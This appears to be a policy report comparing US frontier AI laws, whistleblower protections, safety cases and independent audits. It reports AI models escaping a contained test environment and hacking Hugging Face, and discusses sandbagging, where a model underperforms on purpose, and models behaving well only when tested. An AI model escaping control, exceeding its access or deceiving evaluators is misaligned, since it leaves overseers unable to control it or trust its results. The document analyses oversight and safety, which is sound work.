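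Information about internal deployment goes only to the government. Large developers must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, to California's Office of Emergency Services or to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Both states exempt these summaries from public-records requests, though New York's office may share them with other government bodies. California's law expressly allows officials to share incident reports and employees' reports with the legislature, but does not mention the internal-use summaries. California's lawmakers may therefore learn least about internal deployment, which is already the hardest stage for outsiders to observe.

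The table sets out the main differences, using the amended RAISE text that the New York State Senate publishes.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Framework wording | Describes how the developer "approaches" each topic | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Other schedules for internal-use summaries | Developer chooses a reasonable one | Office must agree to it |
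| Registration | None | Large developers file ownership and contact details at least every two years, and share the office's costs |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general; the office can also fine a developer $1,000 a day for not registering |
| Power to add disclosure duties by regulation | None | Office may add reporting and publication duties |
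| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None |

New York's registration resembles a licence, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current filing, but the office does not judge whether the model is safe. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* calls the framework requirements in New York and California identical, while Kodama and Chen think New York demands more detail. The ten topics a framework must cover match almost word for word, so the practical difference will probably come from the power to make regulations. New York's office could define "in detail" by regulation, whereas California would need a new statute.

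Both laws require every frontier developer to publish a release report, but the fines for failing to do so apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model above the threshold, publish nothing, and face no fine under either act.

### How disclosure could change conduct

Publishing a document does not make a model safer, so the case for disclosure depends on what people do because of it.

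The most direct effect of both laws is that a large developer commits a civil violation if it fails to follow its own safety framework. Previously, a developer that broke a voluntary safety policy risked mainly embarrassment. A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is also a civil violation, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The company's lawyers therefore have a reason to ask the safety team whether each sentence is true before anyone publishes it. If the framework requires a test before every release, somebody now has to check that the test took place.

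Disclosure also lets people compare companies. An investor can ask why one developer tests for a danger that another ignores, and a researcher with two job offers can read both frameworks. Restaurant hygiene grades work similarly where owners must by law display them, but inspectors grade every restaurant on one scale, and the customers who see the grade are the people who might fall ill. AI developers set their own scales, and the victims of a catastrophe may never have used the product. California's legislature called for "standardized" and "objective" reporting, but SB 53 standardises only the list of topics. Comparison will therefore probably depend on a few expert readers, such as rival safety teams and specialised nonprofits.

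Disclosure is also meant to inform lawmakers. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions to fit the technology, and the attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports. New York's office must start recommending changes to the state's law in 2028.

### The first dispute under SB 53

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. In it, the company committed to assessing each new model for four dangers (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and assigning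 the model one of three risk tiers for each danger. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them.

OpenAI did publish assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The omission was conspicuous because the company had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a contained test environment. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations.

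Midas could see only that OpenAI had published no tiers. Staff may have assigned them privately, but SB 53 requires a summary of such assessments at release, so OpenAI would probably still have to explain the omission. Only the attorney general can take the matter to court, and until then it remains an allegation. The episode still supports part of the theory, because a small nonprofit found a possible breach by comparing public documents and could call it a breach of the law only because SB 53 makes frameworks binding.

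SB 53 did not cover the July incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped and went on to break into Hugging Face. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, regards that as a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, saying it should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the law, although Brookings had recorded the company as neutral. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to fix.

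### Who can speak up, about what, and to whom

Outsiders can check whether a developer published what it promised, but usually only staff know whether the published account is true. Disclosure laws therefore need whistleblower protection. The table compares SB 53 with the most ambitious federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released this discussion draft in June.

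| | SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors of almost any business |
| For reporting what | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of any federal law on developing, deploying or operating AI |
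| To whom | The attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a covered colleague who can investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who can investigate |
| Remedy | A court order against retaliation, and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensatory damages and legal fees |
| Internal channel | Large developers must provide an anonymous one | None required |

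Neither list of recipients includes journalists, so an employee who went to the press first would have no protection from these provisions.

California's special protection covers a small group. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. But "illusion" is too strong a word when the report is about lawbreaking, because California's general labour law already protects every employee who reports a suspected breach of a statute to the government or a supervisor. Kodama and Chen explain that such breaches include a developer's failure to follow its own published framework.

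The criticism is fairer when the danger is lawful. Suppose an engineer on a product team finds hundreds of internal agents running without monitoring. If the company promised monitoring in its framework, the engineer can report a breach and the general law applies. If it didn't, there may be no breach to report, and the law protects only staff responsible for risk when they report the danger itself. A vague framework can therefore reduce what employees can safely disclose, as well as what the public can check.

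SB 53 gives the employees it covers fairly strong protection. An employee need only show that the report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can grant an injunction while the case continues, and the injunction stays in force during an appeal. Developers may not use contracts to prevent these disclosures. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes the available relief as limited to injunctions and legal fees. However, the act preserves remedies under other state laws, so an employee may be able to claim damages under those.

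The anonymous channel could matter more in daily practice than the lawsuits. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. At least quarterly, it must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses. Directors can then learn of bad news without depending on the managers responsible for a launch.

The federal draft would pay whistleblowers much more. A worker would first complain to the Department of Labor and, if it reached no final decision within 180 days, could take the case to a federal jury. Employers could not make staff sign these rights away or force them into private arbitration. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft, unlike the California and Illinois laws, would not require employers to tell staff about their rights or to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

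The draft is also less clear about dangers that break no law. Its main definition covers only violations of federal law. It also refers to the statute that protects federal civil servants, which may extend protection to reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but courts would have to decide how this applied to a private company's staff. For three years, the draft would also block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and the Future of Privacy Forum expects SB 53 and the RAISE Act to be among those most affected. California's general whistleblower law would remain in force because it applies to all employers, but with SB 53 blocked, there would be fewer violations to report under it.

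Neither the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, nor the RAISE Act has a whistleblower title. The RAISE Act leaves staff to rely on New York's general labour law. AI company employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection against retaliation since August 2026.

### A weak framework, followed perfectly

A developer could set its danger thresholds so high that no model reaches them, describe modest safeguards, publish everything on time, and never break either law. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The law may even encourage vagueness, since a company that promises less has less to violate. OpenAI ran into difficulty because it had made a specific promise about four dangers and three tiers. A framework that promised only to "consider" loss of control would have given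 Midas very little to check. Brookings asks whether the release reports will gradually become boilerplate.

The fines do little to counter this. California's maximum of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and delaying a launch to finish an assessment could easily cost more.

Supporters of disclosure reply that a weak framework is more likely to be corrected if it is public. Rivals and journalists can point out what is missing, and a developer that weakens its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days. Legislators can see which safeguards most companies already use and require the rest to adopt them. California's legislature expected to return to the subject, and acknowledged in SB 53 that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care". Illinois has since combined similar disclosure duties with mandatory audits, so a disclosure law can at least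 be a first step, although developers' disclosures may not be what persuaded Illinois to go further.

This is a good reply when the weakness is visible and there is time to correct it. It is much less convincing for internal deployment, where the public sees only a general description in the framework and the assessments stay confidential. Verification is also the less developed part of "trust but verify". SB 53 creates no inspectors and gives officials no right to test a model, and Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. Disclosure therefore works best against a developer that lies or retreats from its promises. It works less well against one that reasonably believes its inadequate tests are good enough, describes them accurately and runs them every time, because that developer breaks no rule in either state.

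## The view that developers should have to prove their systems safe

A developer can comply with a disclosure law by honestly describing its tests, even if they are poor. Under a law that requires proof of safety, a developer cannot release a model if nobody can tell whether it would help someone attack a power grid. The developer must first show that the model would not help, or that something else would stop the attack.

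Supporters argue that failing to find a problem does not show that there is none. Suppose testers try a thousand times to get dangerous help out of a model and fail every time. Even if those attempts were a fair sample of what users will ask, the true rate of dangerous answers could be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If people made a million such requests a day, the model could give up to 3,000 dangerous answers. In practice the sample will not be fair, because attackers look for requests the testers never thought of. A clean result is therefore weak evidence of safety until somebody explains why the tests would have caught the danger.

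The developer is best placed to show whether its system is safe because it knows how it trained the model, what earlier versions did and which tests it dropped. A regulator that had to prove danger would start with much less information and have to get most of what it needed from the company it was investigating. A developer can also gain by not looking too hard for problems when the regulator carries the burden of proof. Putting the burden on the developer gives it a reason to look, because every unanswered question then delays its own product. American law has put this burden on the makers of new medicines since 1938.

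Supporters of this view usually want not certainty but a safety case, an argument from evidence that a system is safe for one stated use and setting. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, takes this definition from a Ministry of Defence standard. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), adds that readers should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. A safety case requires more justification than developers' existing documents do. For example, a system card might report that a model solved twelve of forty hacking challenges. In a safety case, the developer would also have to explain why twelve is few enough and, if its safety framework sets the limit at twenty, justify that limit.

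### From Piper Alpha to goal-based rules

Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins) traces the practice to the 1950s, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to 1965. Safety cases became central to offshore oil after an explosion and fire on 6 July 1988 killed 167 men on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental Petroleum. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from one of two pumps and covered the opening with a plate that was not leak-tight. The night shift did not know this and started the pump when the other one failed, and gas escaped and exploded. The platform's firewalls could hold back burning oil but not a blast, and the fire went on to burst the gas pipelines that linked Piper Alpha to other platforms.

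Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry into Piper Alpha, reported in 1990. British offshore rules were then largely prescriptive, and an inspector who visited the platform in June 1988 had found little wrong. Cullen recommended that the operator of every installation submit a safety case to the regulator, and that oversight move from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations, and regulations in 1992 made it illegal to run an offshore installation without a safety case that the Executive had accepted.

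This changed what an operator had to think about. When a rule specifies a firewall, people ask whether the wall meets the specification. In a safety case for the same platform, the operator has to explain what could explode, what the blast would do to the wall, and where the crew would shelter if it fell. The operator must also show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which roughly means until the cost of the next precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

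### How the Nimrod safety case failed

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a pipe at about 400 degrees. Design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created the dangerous layout. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before the accident, should have found the flaw.

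The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, to investigate. In *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems, which drew up most of it, had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fatal one was among them. At the handover, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work. The Ministry of Defence's project team did not read the reports carefully, and later classed the fire hazard as "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed the work off without reading any of BAE's reports. The exercise took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

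Everyone involved tended to assume that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for thirty years. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by assuming that its next model is safe because its last five caused no catastrophe. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's base were the people most likely to know better, but they had no part in the safety case and few knew it existed.

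Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, told nuclear engineers that military safety cases in general had produced "paper safety". He said consultants wrote enormous documents that gave trivial hazards as much space as deadly ones and then sat on a shelf. Cullen had earlier heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases when he investigated the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. Witnesses told him that operators left the writing to consultants, and that auditors followed paper trails without asking whether the safety case was any good.

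Critics of safety cases often cite Nimrod. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, for instance, the accident report named safety cases as a major contributor to the crash. Haddon-Cave's own view was milder. He concluded that a competent safety case would have found the hazard and saved the aircraft, and he still calls the method "invaluable". He wanted the armed forces to write their own safety cases, keep them short and involve front-line staff. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming a system was safe, but Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry has since rejected that idea.

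### Evidence on accidents, and Leveson's charge

Nobody has good evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues at the University of York, where much of the method originated, call the evidence base poor. The main study of effectiveness relied on earlier literature and on interviews with practitioners, most of whom like safety cases. Reports of successful projects are "little more than detailed anecdotes". Better research is hard to do because companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no company will build the same system twice to compare methods. Habli and colleagues think the useful question is whether the money spent on safety cases would do more good in other safety work.

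The offshore record is encouraging but ambiguous. British waters have had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since the new rules, and offshore death rates are lower in Europe than in America. But such disasters are rare under any rules, and Britain changed its regulator at the same time. Norway also set goals for its operators without requiring British-style safety cases, so the benefit may come from goal-based regulation in general.

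Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks safety cases may do harm. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) is the best-known criticism of the method. She mainly argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and are likely to miss or explain away evidence that it isn't. The regulator then reads a well-organised argument for safety and starts to think the same way, when it should act as an adversary. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) goes further, citing research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. Some AI researchers share the worry, and *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* quotes one who expects "bad epistemic effects" on staff whose job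 is to argue that a model is safe.

Other safety engineers dispute how much of this is specific to safety cases. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a mailing-list exchange, Ladkin (2014) asked why the same bias did not affect civil aviation, where private engineers, often employed by the manufacturer, approve designs on the US regulator's behalf. That comparison is less convincing since the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, after which congressional investigators criticised this delegation. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a post on the same list, makes a better point when it mentions companies that submit the same case for the same equipment under both systems. If so, the bias probably comes from letting the manufacturer make the argument, which almost every certification system does to some extent.

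Habli and colleagues accept that confirmation bias is a real risk, but reject the criticism that engineers write safety cases only after development is over. Textbooks on the method do tell engineers to start early, but engineers often do not, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists after-the-fact assurance among common failings. Writing the case late also makes confirmation bias worse, because by then the company has a finished product and wants to hear that it is safe.

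The usual remedy is to appoint people to challenge the safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare the developer to a defence lawyer, whose one-sidedness does little harm as long as there is a prosecutor. They propose challengers at three stages: within the team that writes the case, elsewhere in the company, and outside it. They cite an external review that found a missile defence system could launch by accident. One reviewer said they found this partly because they were not strongly inclined to confirm that the system was safe. The analogy is sound up to a point, but a prosecutor can call witnesses and demand documents, powers that a challenger may lack. QinetiQ had the title of independent adviser but read nothing, so the remedy depends heavily on who the challengers are and what they can demand to see.

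### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "deploying this model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Nobody can test a claim that broad, so the developer breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. At each step, the developer must explain why the narrower claims together establish the broader one. The developer must also state its assumptions and the conditions of use within which the case holds.

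Engineers usually diagram a safety case in one of two notations. Claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) has three main elements, while Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has six, including separate symbols for assumptions and context.

| Part of the safety case | Example | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement to establish | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Claim | Goal |
| Reasoning step | Consider known and new kinds of attack separately | Argument | Strategy |
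| Support | Results of hacking tests | Evidence | Solution |
| Assumption | The tests resemble real attacks | Side-claim | Assumption |
| Conditions of use | Users reach the model only through the developer's servers | Wording of the claim | Context |

The diagram makes it easier to see where an argument is poorly supported, but it can also impress people who have not checked the reasoning. Haddon-Cave has seen GSN charts several yards long and warns that "there is a false comfort in complexity".

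Many safety cases now record defeaters, which are specific reasons why a step might fail. For example, "The evaluators chose tasks that they knew the model was bad at" is a defeater for the claim that a low test score shows inability. Under Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues apply, an open defeater leaves the claim it applies to and every claim above it unsupported. If the Nimrod team had followed this rule, a single open fire hazard would have been enough to stop the sign-off. The developer can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or openly accept the remaining doubt after assessing the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby, who devised the method, see defeaters mainly as a guard against confirmation bias.

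### Inability, control and trustworthiness

Safety cases for AI mostly use one of three arguments. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a given harm even without safeguards (inability), that it might be able to but safeguards would prevent it (control), or that it could but reliably will not (trustworthiness). A fourth type, deference, relies on other AI systems' judgment that the model is safe.

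One danger is that a model helps someone write malicious software. To argue inability, the developer would show that the model fails at such tasks no matter how hard skilled testers push it. To argue control, the developer would show that filters and monitoring catch the requests, and that a determined team paid to beat these safeguards could not. To argue trustworthiness, the developer would need evidence about the model's own dispositions. That is much harder to get, because good behaviour in tests would prove little if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

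Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rest on the claim that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, because developers already test for these capabilities and implicitly make this argument in their system cards. But the argument stops working as models improve. If Anthropic's Mythos is as good at finding vulnerabilities as reported, no one could now argue that it is unable to help hackers. Developers therefore have to switch to arguments based on control or trustworthiness just as the risks grow, and the methods for supporting those arguments are less mature.

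### From top claim to test result

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written jointly by GovAI and AISI researchers, gives the most detailed public example of an inability argument. It uses the Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) framework to set out the steps of an argument about hacking for a hypothetical model.

1. **Top claim.** Deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. A full safety case would have similar branches for weapons and loss of control. The template leaves "unacceptable" without a number, because its authors think nobody can yet evaluate numerical risk thresholds reliably. Someone else has to decide what is acceptable, weighing the model's benefits.
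2. **Known and new attacks.** The developer can test for attacks of a familiar kind. It cannot test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so for those it relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a plan to take the model offline.
3. **A specific attacker.** For known attacks, the developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target. The worked example is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks, who wants to find and exploit a weakness in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.
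4. **Proxy tasks.** Testers cannot let the analyst attack a real power station. They use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. One set of challenges covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them.
5. **A pass mark.** A score means nothing without a comparison. Ideally, real non-experts and apprentices attempt the same challenges with only an internet search to help them, and the apprentices' score becomes the line that the model must not cross.
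6. **The test.** The model might work alone as an agent, work with occasional hints from a person, or help human volunteers in a controlled trial. The right choice depends on how the attacker would probably use it.
7. **The result.** In that set-up, the model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline.
8. **Why the low score is believable.** The testers may not have tried hard enough, so the developer documents its efforts, which should include giving the model tools and training it further on hacking tasks. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Further training is again the main check, because a model that was hiding an ability would find it hard to keep doing so.

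From the bottom up, the argument is that the score was low, the testers drew out the model's full ability, the tasks resembled real hacking, the list of attackers was complete, and the company could handle anything new. If any of these is false, the top claim loses its support.

Goemans and colleagues list many ways this could happen. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the list of attackers may have gaps. A hostile state may have better training data than the testers and get better performance from the same model. A company has strong commercial reasons not to shut down its product, even if it has committed to doing so in its emergency plan. If it has published the weights, it cannot shut the model down at all.

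The third step also looks vulnerable. The template tells developers to test at least the simplest routes to harm, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere. But AI models have uneven abilities, and one that is useless to a beginner could still save an expert months of work. The template also measures whether a model makes an attacker more skilled but says little about whether it lets the same attacker hit many more targets at once, a gap the template acknowledges.

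The part on new kinds of attack has drawn the sharpest criticism. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches evidence directly to the claim that the model poses no such risk, without arguing why that evidence is enough. A policy document on monitoring shows that the company plans to monitor, but not that the monitoring would detect a new kind of attack. Barrett and colleagues found the same problem in a different way. Their method requires a risk assessment for any remaining doubt about the monitoring, but nobody can assess the risk of an attack they cannot describe.

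### How doubt adds up

Suppose a safety case has three steps, all of which must hold, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the steps are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. With ten such steps, it is about 60%. A safety case can therefore look convincing at every step and still be quite likely to contain a mistake.

Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fragment of one branch of the hacking template, the claim that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The developer would have to spot the attack within one day, revise the safety case within another five and shut the model down within one more. They gave these steps illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80%. Multiplying these by their confidence in the four assumptions that link the steps gave about 20% for the whole claim. For the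 claim to reach 95%, the three steps and four assumptions would each need 99.3%.

The steps are rarely independent. The same team may run the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown on one budget, so a company that is bad at one is probably bad at the others. If the testers did not know how to draw out a model's abilities, they will underestimate both its ability to find weaknesses and its ability to exploit them. The correct calculation multiplies the chance that the first step holds by the chance that the second holds *given that the first does*, and so on. A reviewer who does not know how the steps are related can only give a range for the chance that they all hold.

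| Steps, each at 95% | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 | 65% | 70% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |

The lowest figure applies if no two steps fail together, because the doubts about each step then add up in full. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly attribute this figure to independence. The highest applies if the steps always fail together. Shared causes of failure therefore make a long chain of reasoning somewhat safer than multiplying the steps' probabilities would imply.

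A control argument with many layers of defence depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose a developer has two safeguards that each miss 5% of attacks, and either one is enough to stop an attack. If their failures are independent, both miss one attack in 400. If the same attacks get past both, they miss one in 20, and the second safeguard adds nothing.

A result of 60% means a 60% chance that every step in the argument holds, but the model may be harmless even if a step fails. The method also penalises thoroughness, because stating another assumption always lowers the score, even though the argument depends on that assumption whether or not it is stated. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend probabilities mainly for less critical systems and for weighing remaining doubts. The probabilities are also guesses. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models instead of a panel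 of human experts to estimate them, which may make the guesses easier to reproduce but doesn't ensure they are correct.

The possibility that a safety argument is wrong matters most when the claimed risk is very small. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If the argument that a system meets such a target has a one in twenty chance of being faulty, that chance is far larger than the risk being estimated. Nuclear engineers face the same problem, but they have decades of data on how pumps and valves fail.

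### What a regulator would do with a safety case

A law that requires approval before release, as the proposed MONITOR Act would, needs something for the agency to approve. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, regulators in several countries will not license an operator until they have approved its safety case. An AI regulator could respond to one in four ways:

- **Accept it**, for a stated use. A case that covers access through the developer's servers would not cover publishing the weights.
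- **Query it.** The agency might ask why no real apprentices attempted the hacking challenges, and wait for an answer.
- **Refuse it**, if a defeater stays open or the evidence does not support the claim. The developer could then add safeguards, narrow the release or withdraw the model.
- **Require an update** when circumstances change. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case that allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, and for a limited amount of further training. Once the model passes those margins, the developer has to write a new one. A new way round the safeguards could also trigger an update.

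GovAI's proposal includes weaker versions too. A government could require developers to submit safety cases but have no power to block a release, so that officials learn to judge safety cases before they have to make decisions based on them. A court could also use a safety case after an accident to decide whether the developer had been negligent.

Buhl and colleagues admit that specific rules have advantages over safety cases. Outsiders can read a rule and see whether a company has followed it. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and assessing it depends heavily on the judgement of officials who may grow too close to the industry. They still favour safety cases for frontier AI, because nobody knows which rules would be adequate, developers have most of the expertise, and the few companies involved can afford the work. They suggest that regulators turn good practice into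 fixed rules later, as each level of capability becomes familiar. Feakins and colleagues object to a similar idea elsewhere in the AI literature, because safety cases exist to avoid rigid standards. The objection seems weaker if the rules apply only to older, well-understood types of model.

AISI has concentrated on making the method work. Since 2024 it has run a programme of safety case "sketches", partly in collaboration with AI companies. Each sketch is a best guess at how an argument for a particular safeguard would go. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a process for use inside a company. One team writes the safety case, and a red team tries to break it and sends it back if it succeeds. The case reaches the decision-maker only once the red team has failed to break it. They also say that nobody can yet write a full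 and correct safety case for a frontier AI system.

GovAI argues that a developer that cannot make an adequate safety case for a dangerous system should not deploy it. On this view, the gap in the science is a reason to hold back the system rather than postpone the legal duty. Whether that amounts to a ban depends on how strong a case developers can make for current models and how strict the regulator is.

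The timing of a safety case matters nearly as much as its strictness. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases mostly justify a release after the fact, whereas in other industries safety cases are valuable mainly because they shape the design. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made over years, and the final tests only help to confirm it. To do the same, an AI developer would start the safety case before training, when it can still remove information about dangerous biology from the data or choose a design that is easier to monitor. British nuclear regulators comment on early drafts of safety cases for this reason. An AI regulator that saw the safety case only at release would be judging a finished model, which the developer's own staff might have been using for months.

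## The view that outsiders should check developers and be able to stop them

A developer's own staff choose the evidence for its safety case, write the argument and usually hope for a particular answer. Supporters of outside checks think better methods cannot fix this while developers are racing each other. Suppose a company gets an ambiguous test result two weeks before a launch, and repeating the test would take a month. Waiting would mostly hurt the company, which would lose customers to a rival, but if the model caused a disaster, most of the harm would fall on strangers. Under that pressure, even honest managers might conclude that the result is probably fine.

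This argument has support in both American parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs, a Democrat, says "no industry gets to police itself", and her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, calls for "an outside set of eyes" on the companies' work. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders with organisations as different as Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. They complained that neither lawmakers nor the public can tell whether companies keep even their own commitments.

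An outsider who can only give advice is easy to ignore. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, the industry's own inspectors complained for years, but the plant shut down only when a regulator ordered it to. Most people who hold this view therefore want someone to have the legal power to stop a model. They disagree about whether licensed private firms or a public regulator should do the checking, and whether developers should need permission before releasing a model.

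### What a private auditor would examine

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors examine AI developers in confidence and publish their conclusions, much as accountants hired by listed companies examine books that the public never sees. They argue that disclosure alone cannot justify trust in a developer, because many of the important details, such as how it protects its weights, should stay secret and require expertise to interpret. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which do or could do such work. They know the practical problems well, but some of their employers would gain from a bigger market for audits.

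The auditors would verify what the company says about its safety and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. For example, if a company said it monitored all its internal agents, they would check its records to see whether it did, and then assess whether the monitoring was good enough.

The proposal covers a wider range of risks than the catastrophic ones addressed in US law, including deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would assess the whole company, because a model can pass every test while its owner protects the weights poorly or lets a sales executive overrule the safety team. They would need to interview staff and examine the model's internals, the training process, governance records and how the company allocates computing power.

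Developers will worry about leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest letting AI tools summarise material that is too secret to share. Using summaries seems riskier, because the auditors would have to trust both the summary and the material the company gave the tool.

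An audit can go out of date within days if the developer changes the model. Each finding would therefore state the conditions under which it holds, and would expire when those conditions no longer applied. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. They would review the company again after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes daily.

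Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Speak mainly to the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's word, and assess risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
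| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted about the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

For now, an audit cannot rule out that a determined company has deceived its auditors. Audits are more useful against honest mistakes, which disclosure laws handle badly. An auditor with access to a developer's tests could point out that the tests are inadequate.

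Brundage and colleagues recognize that audits could become a formality. They want auditors to define their own criteria instead of using those the company prefers, and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want the government to create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of US listed companies, with the power to withdraw an auditing firm's accreditation.

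### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, called it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits start in 2028. It is otherwise similar to the California and New York laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

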